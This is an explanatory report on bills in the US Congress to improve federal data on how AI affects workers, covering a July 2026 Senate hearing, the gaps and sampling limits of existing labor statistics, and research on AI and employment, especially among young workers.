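# The push in the US Congress for better data on how AI affects workers

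## What did lawmakers ask for in July 2026, and where do their bills stand?

Since late 2025, members of the US Congress have introduced several bills to improve federal data on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects workers. Federal agencies already publish detailed figures on employment, pay and hiring, but these include little about which workers use AI, which of their tasks it changes, or whether an employer hired fewer people because of it. Some of the bills would add questions to existing surveys, while others would have employers or AI companies report what they know, either by law or voluntarily.

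On July 29, 2026, the Subcommittee on Employment and Workplace Safety of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) held a hearing on the subject. Its Republican chair, Jim Banks of Indiana, and its ranking Democrat, John Hickenlooper of Colorado, both used the hearing to urge support for the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill they sponsor together.

### What Banks and Hickenlooper asked for

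In his opening statement (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Holds Hearing on The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, 2026), Banks said that the predicted mass displacement of workers had not begun. He saw somewhat weaker entry-level hiring, with AI as one of several causes, and he thought AI was changing tasks more than jobs. Existing labor statistics, he said, "too often fail to tell us how occupations' tasks are changing", which occupations will grow or shrink, and how workers move between jobs because of AI. Billions of dollars in job-training spending depend on such information. Banks also tied the bill to economic competition with China, so its supporters can back it for different reasons.

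"Informed policy starts with good data," Hickenlooper said, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). He also described a second bill, still in preparation, that would bring together educators, employers and intermediaries in a region to offer credentials, apprenticeships and training that use AI. Unlike the PREPARE Act, which is mainly about measurement, that bill is mainly about training.

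The PREPARE Act would direct the Department of Labor to recruit around 20 AI experts and set up an AI Workforce Research Hub, as FedScoop's *Labor-focused Senate bill seeks better data on AI's workforce impact* reported when the senators introduced it. The bill would also put better AI questions in federal surveys, give researchers wider access to federal workforce data, hold prize competitions, and start a pilot project to produce statistics on how workers move between occupations as AI affects them, according to a list from the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper. The government would also publish short- and medium-term forecasts for occupations. Ascott (2026), in *U.S. Senate Wants Better Data On AI's Workforce Impact Before Crafting Policy*, notes that these forecasts would have to show their uncertainty instead of giving a single prediction.

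Under the bill, AI developers and the businesses that use their products could voluntarily share anonymized data with the government. Larger employers would have to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff or plant closing. They would do so in the advance notice already required by the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, known as a WARN notice.

### What the witnesses told the subcommittee

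The Senate HELP Committee's official record, *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (2026), lists five witnesses. One of them, Ken Clark, runs EmployIndy, the workforce board for Indianapolis and the surrounding county. Workforce boards are local bodies that connect employers, job seekers and training programs under federal law. In *AI Is Not the Story We've Been Told*, Clark (2026) argued that AI will reshape far more jobs than it replaces. He gave the example of a new hospital in Indianapolis where AI will draft summaries of patient records so that nurses spend less time at a computer. Those nurses would have the same employer and occupation, so a count of employed nurses would not show the change.

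Clark's difficulty is getting information early enough. Workforce boards rely on general labor market information, performance data from training programs, and WARN notices. These sources show past labor market conditions and upcoming large layoffs, but give little warning that the work within an occupation is changing. He supported the PREPARE Act because he expects it to supply earlier information. He wanted that information at a local level because AI will affect a city that depends on logistics differently from one that depends on finance.

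Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center at Indiana University, also backed the bill but had more doubts about whether it would work as written. The bill relies on existing federal and state data systems, and Rogers (2026), in *Written Testimony of Carol O. Rogers*, judged their readiness to be mixed. She thinks highly of the wage records that employers file with state agencies every quarter for unemployment insurance, and believes Washington undervalues them. She was less satisfied with the official classification of occupations, which agencies revise too slowly to keep up with AI, and with what employers report about themselves, because they have no common method for reporting it.

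Her main request at the hearing was for standard definitions, so that people measuring AI's effects are measuring the same thing. Another witness, Palagashvili (2026), reports in *AI and the American Workforce* that estimates of the share of businesses that used AI in 2025 run from 9 percent to 78 percent, depending on the source and on what counts as using AI. Without agreed definitions, new surveys could just add more estimates to that range.

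Rogers also gave an example of how hard the current data are to interpret. Since 2022, job postings in Indiana have fallen by 41 percent in occupations with high AI exposure, where AI could do a large share of the tasks, and by 35 percent in less exposed occupations. But advertised pay rose by 16 percent in the exposed group and 11 percent in the less exposed group. Rogers read this as a repricing of work more than a mass elimination of jobs. Her center can estimate exposure for every county in Indiana, but it does not know how employers there are using AI, and it cannot tell from exposure scores whether AI contributed to the fall in postings.

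Liya Palagashvili, a labor economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told the senators that early evidence does not show broad job loss from AI. The clearest cause for concern is young workers trying to enter occupations highly exposed to AI, and even there it is uncertain how much AI is responsible. She called the PREPARE Act a constructive response but asked for measures it does not contain. Congress could direct agencies to link businesses' reports of their AI use to their hiring and pay records, so that researchers could directly compare firms that use AI with firms that do not. It could also add occupations to wage records, which would let researchers see which jobs are growing.

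Palagashvili also wants a timely official count of new businesses that are unlikely to have employees, a request that came out of her research on self-employed people. From early 2024 to early 2026, applications to start businesses that showed no sign of hiring soon rose by 26.8 percent in sectors with high AI exposure and fell by 0.4 percent in construction and wholesale trade, the comparison group. She cautioned that this does not prove AI was the cause. But it does expose a weakness in studies that use company payroll records, because a young worker missing from a payroll may be unemployed or may be working alone for several clients.

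Justin Heck leads research at Opportunity@Work, a nonprofit that promotes hiring by skill instead of by degree. His group analyzed 130 million job changes over ten years and identified what it calls gateway jobs, which people move into from low-wage work and later leave for better-paid work. In customer service, for example, representatives learn persuasion and judgment by dealing with angry callers, and can later move into sales or human resources. Heck (2026) warned in *Written Testimony of Justin Heck* that AI could take over the difficult calls and leave the worker supervising a chatbot. The worker would still have a job but would stop learning the skills needed for the next one.

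This is hard for any statistical agency to measure, because neither a layoff count nor an employment count would pick it up. The damage would appear years later, as a promotion or a move that did not happen. The PREPARE Act's pilot project on movements between occupations comes closest to covering it. When Senator Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin asked about gaps in the data, Heck replied that much of the information on such movements arrives two to three years late, according to Rev's transcript, *AI Effects on Workforce Hearing*.

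The fifth witness, Jonathan Liebert, heads the Better Business Bureau of Southern Colorado and has trained more than 5,500 people to use AI. *Written Testimony of Jonathan A. Liebert* (Liebert, 2026) mostly concerns that kind of training for small organizations, but it also recommends timely data on tasks, with enough geographic detail for local agencies to spot trouble before layoffs begin. Liebert also observed that many organizations already use AI informally while their leaders believe adoption has not started. A survey of managers alone would miss that use, which is a reason to survey workers as well.

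No witness opposed the bill, but the panel was a friendly one. Clark and Rogers came from Banks's home state, and Liebert from Hickenlooper's. The panel included nobody from the federal statistical agencies that would do the work, and no AI developer, large employer or labor union. The hearing is good evidence that people who use labor data want more of it, but it shows much less about whether the agencies could provide it or how companies would respond to new requests.

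Witnesses' views on jobs were also more mixed than the sponsor's account suggests. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Examines How AI is Reshaping America's Workforce* (2026) says they agreed that AI was changing tasks more than replacing workers outright. That fairly describes what they said about the present. But Heck wrote that a future in which AI assists workers is a possibility and "not the default", and Clark cited research predicting job losses concentrated in particular occupations even if total employment holds steady.

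### The agencies, and how a bill gives them work and money

Two agencies would carry out most of these proposals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in the Department of Labor, publishes the main figures on employment, wages and prices. The Census Bureau, in the Department of Commerce, surveys households and businesses, and does some of this work for BLS. For example, Census Bureau staff conduct the interviews for the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that produces the unemployment rate, and BLS publishes the labor results. The Census Bureau also runs the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks companies whether they use AI.

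A law that directed only the Department of Labor would therefore leave out some of the most useful surveys. The PREPARE Act's pilot project involves the secretaries of both departments, the director of the Census Bureau and the chief statistician of the United States, who coordinates federal statistics from the White House budget office. States also matter because they hold the wage records.

A bill goes first to the committee that handles its subject. The committee may hold a hearing to collect testimony, as the Senate subcommittee did in July, but it moves a bill forward through a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Chamber leaders then decide whether to schedule it for floor debate. In the Senate, a contested bill usually needs 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the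 president. Congress often folds small bills into a larger one instead of voting on them separately.

A law can authorize spending on a program without providing the money, which Congress normally appropriates in separate annual bills. BLS and the Census Bureau get their money from different bills. Congress could therefore pass the PREPARE Act and leave an agency to do the new work with its existing budget. Rogers thought the five-year sum anticipated for better BLS forecasting was unlikely to be enough and urged senators to treat it as a minimum, but BLS has no guarantee of receiving even that amount without an appropriation.

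### The bills, from November 2025 to June 2026

Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the first of these bills, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025. It would require reports on jobs lost or gained because of AI. Banks, Hickenlooper, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire and Jon Husted of Ohio introduced the PREPARE Act on December 3, and Roger Marshall of Kansas had joined them by the time of the hearing. Senators also raised the subject in a letter in March 2026.

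Two more Senate bills followed. The Workforce Transparency Act, introduced on April 30, would rely on voluntary disclosure by companies that develop or use AI. The AI DATA Act, introduced in June, would write several labor surveys into law and require that they measure AI's effects. In the House, Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, introduced the AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement (AWARE) Act on June 22 (Office of Representative Tim Walberg, *Chairman Walberg Leads Bill to Modernize Workforce Data for Age of AI*, 2026).

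| Bill | Chamber | Main device | Step reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Senate | Required reports on jobs lost or gained because of AI | Introduced November 2025 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339) | Senate | Survey questions, research hub, forecasts, layoff disclosure | In the HELP Committee as of August 13, 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act (S. 4476) | Senate | Voluntary company data, with reports by the Labor Department | Referred to the HELP Committee April 30, 2026 |
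| AI DATA Act (S. 4742) | Senate | Labor surveys written into law and directed to measure AI's effects | Introduced June 2026 |
| AWARE Act (H.R. 9381) | House | Required BLS statistics on AI use at work | Approved in committee, with amendments, June 25, 2026 |

The AWARE Act moved fastest. The House Education and Workforce Committee, which Walberg chairs, approved it by 19 votes to 14 three days after he introduced it. The committee changed the text first, so descriptions of the original bill may no longer match it in every detail. As of August 10, that vote was the latest action on record, according to Modern Action, a website that explains legislation. South Michigan News' *House Education and Workforce Committee Advances 10 Bills* reported that the same committee has also advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to modernize state workforce data systems.

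The PREPARE Act has sponsors from both parties and a hearing behind it, but it had not advanced as far through Congress. Ascott found that it was still with the HELP Committee in mid-August, more than eight months after its introduction. Walberg chairs a full committee and could put his own bill before it, while Banks and Hickenlooper lead only a subcommittee.

All of these bills compete for floor time with many others. On the day of the AWARE Act vote, the House Science Committee passed ten AI bills of its own (Office of Representative Zoe Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills*, 2026). By September 14, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). On September 17, the news site Broadband Breakfast reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee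 over the summer but none had reached the House floor.

The sponsors have little time left because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress and start over in committee.

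## What can federal statistics already show about AI and jobs?

Federal statistics can already show whether employment is falling nationwide and, with some delay, which occupations are shrinking. They contain much less about who uses AI at work, and very little that links an employer's use of AI to what happened to its workers. Mary Beech, a former Labor Department official, reviewed these statistics in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, published by Equitable Growth in August 2026. She found that they cannot yet show conclusively whether or how AI is changing the labor market.

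Most of the bills in Congress would change or add to sources that already exist. Eight of these matter most.

| Source | Who answers, and how often | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | About 60,000 households, monthly | Employment, unemployment and occupation, by age, sex, race and education | AI use; changes in small occupations |
| Payroll survey (Current Employment Statistics) | About 121,000 businesses and government agencies, monthly | Jobs, hours and pay, by industry and place | Occupations; workers' characteristics; the self-employed |
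| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) | Roughly 16,000 establishments, monthly | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs, by industry | Occupations; AI use |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Hundreds of thousands of employers, with yearly results | Jobs and wages in more than 800 occupations, by industry and place | Short-term changes; the self-employed; AI use |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) | Panels of about 200,000 businesses, every two weeks | Whether a business uses AI or expects to | What happened to its individual workers |
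| Annual Business Survey | 300,000 to 850,000 businesses, yearly | Use of AI and related technologies, in some years only | Recent use; how many jobs changed |
| Unemployment insurance claims | People who file for benefits, weekly | Job loss among people who file | First-time job seekers; most independent contractors |
| O*NET | Workers and occupational experts, on a rolling schedule | Tasks, skills and tools in more than 900 occupations | Numbers of jobs; change over time |

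### What each source is good for

The monthly jobs report combines the CPS with the payroll survey, which BLS uses to estimate how many jobs employers added or cut. The CPS counts people, including the self-employed, while the payroll survey counts jobs, so a person on two payrolls appears twice. The payroll survey can also detect much smaller changes in the total. BLS's *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* puts the threshold for a statistically significant monthly change at about 136,000 jobs in the payroll survey and about 600,000 people in the CPS.

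According to the Census Bureau, one person usually answers the Current Population Survey for the whole household. That person probably knows whether a spouse has a job, but may not know whether the spouse uses a chatbot for work. This is a reason to be cautious about adding AI questions to the survey.

Even the payroll figures can keep changing long after they are first published. GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, gives July 2023 as an example. BLS first estimated that employers had added 187,000 jobs that month. As more employers replied, it changed the figure to 157,000 and then 236,000. Later it compared its sample with unemployment insurance tax records, which cover about 97 percent of employment, and revised the figure to 184,000 and finally 148,000. An AI effect of a few tens of thousands of jobs in a single month could be hard to detect amid revisions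 of that size.

An employer that uses AI to do junior work may stop hiring juniors without laying anybody off. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) counts hires separately from layoffs and quits, so it can distinguish a hiring freeze from a wave of dismissals. But it breaks these counts down by industry, not occupation, so it can't show whether a drop in hiring at software companies involved programmers, salespeople or office staff. Equitable Growth puts the survey's sample at roughly 16,000 establishments, but that figure was already in use in 2020 and may be out of date.

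The yearly occupational wage survey is the best source of detail on occupations. Employers report how many people they have in each kind of job, and BLS publishes the results for states and metropolitan areas. To get that detail, BLS pools three years of responses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026). Consecutive yearly estimates therefore share about two-thirds of their data. If employers suddenly cut a tenth of the jobs in an occupation, the next estimate could show only part of the drop.

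None of these four surveys asks about AI. The main sources on businesses' use of AI are two other Census Bureau surveys. The faster one, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), publishes results that are less than a month old. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, puts the BTOS response rate at about 10 to 15 percent. At that rate, a panel of 200,000 businesses would produce 20,000 to 30,000 replies. That is plenty for a national figure, but the Census Bureau withholds about 28 percent of the state-level figures to protect confidentiality.

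BTOS results also depend heavily on wording. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in producing goods or services. It then changed the question to cover any business function, and the share answering yes rose from 10 to 17 percent. Combining the two series would therefore show a surge in AI use that did not happen.

The core BTOS question is yes-or-no, so a company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its call center. In the winter of 2023–24, and again in late 2025 and early 2026, the Census Bureau added a longer set of questions about how businesses use AI and whether it has raised or lowered their employment.

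The Annual Business Survey has a much larger sample and room for more detailed questions, but the Census Bureau asks about AI only in some years and publishes the results slowly. The 2023 survey asked about 2020 to 2022, and the figures came out in the fall of 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the figures cover almost none of the period in which generative AI, which produces text, images and code, spread through offices. A newer Census Bureau survey is due to ask businesses how much they spend on AI, but by mid-2026 only its 2023 results were available.

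The government publishes unemployment insurance claims every week, which makes them the fastest official sign of job loss. But people who have not recently had a job generally cannot claim benefits, and neither can most independent contractors. BLS found that most unemployed people in 2022 did not apply for benefits. Claims are therefore a poor guide to unemployment among graduates looking for a first job, the group that most worried witnesses at the Senate hearing.

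Unlike the other sources, O*NET describes jobs but doesn't count them. The Labor Department's Employment and Training Administration publishes it, and researchers use its lists of tasks to estimate AI exposure. Occupation profiles are based on an average of only 71 observations each, and some of the information dates from 2006, Equitable Growth reports. From 2008 to 2017 the agency updated roughly 100 of nearly 1,000 occupations a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market*. At that rate, updating them all would take about a decade. An exposure score may therefore compare a current AI model with a job description that is many years old.

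### Fast figures with little detail on occupations

The payroll survey comes out within about a month, but it sorts jobs by what the employer produces. A programming job at a bank counts as finance, and one at a hospital counts as health care. If AI reduced the need for programmers everywhere, the losses would spread across many industries and might not stand out in any of them.

An industry's employment figures can also change when the work itself stays the same. The Congressional Research Service gives an example from the 1990s, when American manufacturers contracted out production work to staffing firms. Federal statistics then counted those jobs under employment services instead of manufacturing, and the shift was large enough to affect whether the number of production jobs in manufacturing appeared to rise or fall.

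Agencies also can't report separately on a new occupation until they add it to the official classification. Data scientists, for example, were part of a catch-all group of mathematical occupations until they got their own category in the 2018 revision. The next revision is due to take effect in 2028, so an occupation that emerged around AI in 2024 or 2025 may have no separate figures until then.

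The Current Population Survey (CPS) comes closest to combining speed with occupational detail. Interviewers ask people every month what kind of work they do, but the sample is small.

### How small a change the CPS can detect

Suppose the survey includes 50,000 employed people in a given month, and an occupation holds 0.2 percent of all jobs. About 100 respondents would work in that occupation. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance, would then be roughly 1/√100 of the estimate, or 10 percent. If the occupation shrank by 5 percent, the survey would include about 95 of its workers instead of 100, a difference that could easily come from chance in which households were sampled.

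The assumption of 50,000 is realistic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* puts the 2026 sample at 60,000 households, some of which do not respond. As a rough check, the CPS files behind the employment estimates in the CDC's *Technical Info* contain 697,000 to 925,000 records a year, or about 58,000 to 77,000 a month. The lower end is probably closer to the current number because response rates have fallen. With 58,000 respondents, the survey would include 116 people in the occupation, and the standard error would be about 9 percent.

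BLS also publishes a formula that takes account of the survey's design. In Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018), the standard error of an estimated number of people, x, is:

se(x) = √[(α + βN) × (x − x²/N)]

Here N is the civilian population aged 16 and over, outside institutions such as prisons. BLS publishes values of α and β for different groups. Its examples use a population of 250 million and 156 million employed people, so an occupation with 0.2 percent of jobs would have 312,000 workers. The examples include unemployed men, who are also a small share of the population, but no single occupation. With the values for unemployed men (α = 1,050.17 and β = 0.00000883), the standard error for the occupation is about 32,000 workers, again about 10 percent. Employment and population have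 both grown since 2018, but that hardly affects the percentage.

Detecting a change is harder than estimating a level because both months' estimates contain sampling error. For unemployed men, BLS multiplies the monthly standard error by 1.10 to get the standard error of a month-to-month change. The factor would be about 1.41 if the two samples were unrelated, but many households stay in the survey from one month to the next, so some of the sampling error cancels out. BLS generally treats a change as statistically significant only if it is at least 1.645 times its standard error.

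On these figures, the occupation would have to lose about 58,000 workers, or 18 percent of the total, in one month. A 5 percent fall would be fewer than 16,000 workers.

Averaging several months of data reduces the standard error, but by less than it would if each month's sample were new. The Census Bureau interviews the same households repeatedly over a 16-month period, so three months of data contain far fewer than three times as many different people as one month. In the BLS example of Black employment, the standard error of a quarterly average is 86 percent of the monthly error, compared with 58 percent for three unrelated samples. If the factors in that example also applied to the occupation, the occupation would still have to shrink by about 13 percent from one quarter to the next for BLS to be confident of a fall.

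Pooling also delays the result and blurs the timing. If an occupation lost 5 percent of its jobs at the start of March, its average for January to March would fall by less than 2 percent. The Census Bureau did not conduct the CPS in October 2025 because government funding had lapsed, according to its *CPS Basic Monthly Footnotes*, so any average that includes that month lacks a month of data.

BLS provides standard errors for its CPS estimates from January 2026 onward, which makes it easier to compare two groups in the same month. But it warns users not to apply them to changes over less than 17 months, because the samples overlap.

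Researchers can reduce the sampling error by grouping occupations. If the occupations most exposed to AI accounted for 20 percent of all jobs, about 10,000 respondents would work in them. The standard error of the group's estimated employment would be around 1 percent, so a 5 percent fall would be detectable. But the group could include both programmers and customer service representatives, and growth in one occupation could hide a loss in another.

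The CPS can include too few workers to answer narrower questions reliably. If one worker in ten in the original occupation is aged 22 to 25, the survey would include about ten of them, and the standard error would be over 30 percent. Goldschlag therefore considers the CPS unsuitable for studying groups like young programmers, the workers Palagashvili was most concerned about.

### Separate records of AI use and of workers

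A larger CPS sample would show more clearly which occupations are shrinking, but not which of their workers use AI. Researchers usually fill that gap with exposure scores. They give each worker in the CPS the score for their occupation, then compare employment in high- and low-scoring occupations. This method treats an accountant whose firm forbids AI the same as one who uses it all day.

The Census Bureau's business surveys, such as BTOS, can show that a company uses AI, but the answers aren't linked to records of whom that company hired, whom it dismissed and what it paid them. Equitable Growth finds this especially frustrating because the bureau also holds detailed data on workers and their employers, partly from state wage records. The Congressional Research Service says the bureau's surveys can be linked with data on employment at the same businesses over time. The data therefore remain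 unlinked partly because of priorities, access and staff time.

Linking would not fix unreliable answers about AI use, though. Goldschlag points out that some people use AI without knowing it, because it is built into other software. Their idea of what counts as AI may also change as the technology does, so a business could answer "no" one year and "yes" the next without having changed anything.

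### Why the figures cannot isolate AI

Even a perfect count of jobs by occupation would not show why the number changed. In the payroll survey, employers report how many people they paid, but the form has no space to explain a change. The occupational wage survey has the same limit. Employment in an occupation can fall because of higher interest rates, weaker sales or earlier over-hiring. The effects of remote work are especially hard to separate from those of AI because many jobs that people can do from home are also highly exposed to AI.

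Asking employers directly can help a little. In the longer BTOS questions, businesses say whether AI has increased or decreased their employment, but not by how many people. Goldschlag expects such answers to become less useful over time. A company that adopts AI may also reorganize its departments and buy new equipment, and after a few years its managers may not know which of these changes affected staffing.

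AI also affects some businesses that do not use it. A translation agency could lose customers to AI, lay off half its translators, and truthfully report that it has not adopted the technology. The Congressional Research Service argues that employers therefore cannot report the full effect of AI, which depends partly on what their customers, suppliers and competitors do.

Its alternative is to measure how employers are adopting AI, how that changes what workers do, and how employment changes in each occupation. Federal agencies already collect some data on each of these, but mostly from different employers and at different times. Researchers would still need to estimate what would have happened without AI, for example by comparing similar businesses that adopted it at different times. Those estimates would be much easier to make if all the data covered the same businesses.

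### The 2019 request to BLS, and what followed

Many of these gaps were known before ChatGPT. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained of "insufficient data on the impact technology is having on the American workforce" in its report on the spending law for fiscal year 2019. It encouraged the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to develop a strategy for understanding how automation, digitization and AI were changing employment, and directed the agency to report on its progress within 90 days. BLS's *Fiscal Year 2020 Activities in Support of Measuring the Effects of New Technology* reproduces the instruction, which was not in the law itself and did not require BLS to collect any new data.

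GAO's *Workforce Automation* (March 2019) similarly reported that federal data did not identify the causes of shifts in employment, so nobody could tell whether a change came from new technology or something else. GAO staff also visited companies, including a medical center that had bought mobile robots to carry linens and waste. The robots eliminated 17 positions, but the center had moved the workers into other jobs, so they would not have appeared in a count of layoffs. GAO recommended that the Labor Department find ways to track such effects, for example by asking workers or firms whether technology had caused job losses, shorter hours or substantial changes in tasks.

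BLS hired the polling company Gallup to review the research and propose new data to collect, and published the resulting report in February 2020. Gallup found that no statistical agency, in the United States or abroad, had a comprehensive way to measure the effects of AI and automation on work. BLS could report unemployment by occupation, but not job openings or hires. Business surveys had too little detail about what particular technologies did, and there was no regular, up-to-date account of the tasks in each job.

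Gallup's cheapest proposal was to redesign the occupational wage survey so that people could compare its results from year to year, which would need extra staff work but no new data. Gallup also proposed a yearly supplement to JOLTS that would record openings and hires by occupation. That would cost much more because BLS would have to enlarge and redesign the sample.

Another proposal was a new long-term study that would follow young people's skills, tasks and jobs as they aged. An earlier study had about 9,000 participants, too few to cover some of even the broadest occupational groups. Gallup recommended 30,000. If BLS needed at least 100 workers in an occupation before it could report on it, a study of that size would cover only 17 percent of detailed occupations, and one with 50,000 participants would cover 23 percent.

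The most ambitious idea was a list of all economically meaningful tasks, showing whether people or machines perform each one. O*NET was a starting point, but it describes tasks separately for each occupation. Food service workers and loan clerks both accept payments, for example, but have different task entries. A common list would let BLS follow a task as it moved between occupations, or from people to software. Gallup thought the project would need a formal partnership between BLS and the Census Bureau, and probably legislation to allow it.

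BLS held a conference on the report in June 2020. Panelists, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, recommended asking about technology in household and employer surveys and matching more data between agencies. BLS then set up internal working groups to plan next steps. It also began updating its employment projections every year instead of every two years. In February 2021, the Employment and Training Administration published a pilot study on finding new tasks for O*NET. GAO marked its recommendation as implemented.

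That status reflects studies and planning more than new measurements. In 2026, JOLTS still had no occupational detail, the occupational wage survey still pooled three years of responses, and the CPS had no questions about AI. The Census Bureau went further, asking about AI in several rounds of the Annual Business Survey and, since 2023, in BTOS. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, described people studying AI and automation in 2017 as "flying blind". They later saw enormous progress in the data on advanced technologies but still found important gaps.

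BLS also plans to begin collecting data in 2027 for a new long-term study of young people, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*. BLS was still designing the questionnaire in 2026, so it had a chance to ask about AI from the first interview. But the study will take years to show how participants' careers develop.

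## What does the evidence so far say about AI and employment?

Most of the research published in 2026 has found no widespread job loss from AI in the United States. The main dispute is about workers in their early twenties. In payroll records, their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen well behind their employment in other occupations, but household surveys show a much smaller gap or none. Researchers have not established how much of any gap AI caused.

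### The overall job market

If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen most in the occupations where AI can do the most. SIEPR, Stanford University's institute for economic policy research, found in CPS data that the unemployment rate has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the fifth least exposed.

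The Budget Lab at Yale University also uses the CPS, but it looks at the mix of occupations. Its researchers reasoned in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if generative AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs at greatest risk. Their first report covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI was in wide use, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's update of October 14, 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

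In a gloomier report from November 2026, researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped set up, estimated that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic pace. Irwin and Brown (2026) add in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The 1.5 million estimate depends on the years chosen for the trend. The fall of 700,000 does not, but it has several possible causes, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

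### Young workers on company payrolls

The best-known evidence of harm comes from payroll data held by ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of ADP's client firms. The latest version, from August 2026, includes data through June. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, based on ratings of how far a large language model could do each job's tasks, then compared employment in the groups by age.

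Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent.

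Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13 and 16 percent. Those came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so the rise from 13 to 19 percent partly reflects a change of method. The researchers have since found that the adjusted estimates depend more than they had thought on how they process the data. The 19 percent figure avoids that problem because it is a simple comparison, but it does not adjust for other differences between the two sets of jobs.

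The study also uses data on conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to separate jobs in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from jobs in which they mostly work alongside it. Young workers' employment fell most in the occupations where people most often handed tasks over, and the relationship weakened steadily with age. Where people mainly worked alongside AI, employment was flat or rising. The authors consider this their most direct evidence about how AI might be involved, since higher interest rates would not obviously produce the same pattern.

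They found little difference in pay between more and less exposed jobs. But their figures cover only base salary, and bonuses and company shares matter most in the most exposed, high-income occupations.

### What businesses report

The Census Bureau asked businesses its second set of detailed AI questions in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) from November 17, 2025 to February 8, 2026 (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10 percent of those contacted (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026).

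Eighteen percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Those firms accounted for 32 percent of employment, so they had about twice as many workers on average as firms that didn't use AI. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used AI.

More than 95 percent of AI-using firms reported no effect on their total employment. About 2 percent said AI had reduced it, and Goldschlag notes that roughly as many reported an increase. Firms reported changes to tasks far more often than changes to headcount. Among firms using AI, 44 percent said it helped workers do their tasks, 10 percent said it replaced tasks, and 11 percent said it created new ones.

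These answers are good evidence against mass layoffs, but weaker evidence about young workers. A company that hired eight graduates instead of ten might not report that AI had reduced its employment, especially if it was growing overall. The 2 percent figure is also a share of firms, not jobs, so a family business and a national bank could count equally. If the respondents were typical, about 21,000 of them used AI and only about 400 of those reported a reduction, which is too few for reliable comparisons between many industries.

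Most firms using AI also made limited use of it, with 57 percent using it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the survey asked about (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more functions or invested more in changing their operations around it. The 2 percent figure may therefore rise as companies use AI more widely. But the causation could run the other way if companies already planning to cut costs are more likely to reorganize around AI.

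### Why payroll records and household surveys disagree

The Yale and Stanford findings can both be true. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them held highly exposed jobs in 2022. A 19 percent shortfall in those jobs would equal about 1 percent of all employment in the sample. That is a large loss for one age group, but it would hardly change the national mix of occupations.

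Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with the American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau household survey, and the two sets of results are harder to reconcile. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP payroll data, but by only 2.2 points in the survey. The survey estimate's margin of error included zero but not 13.2 points.

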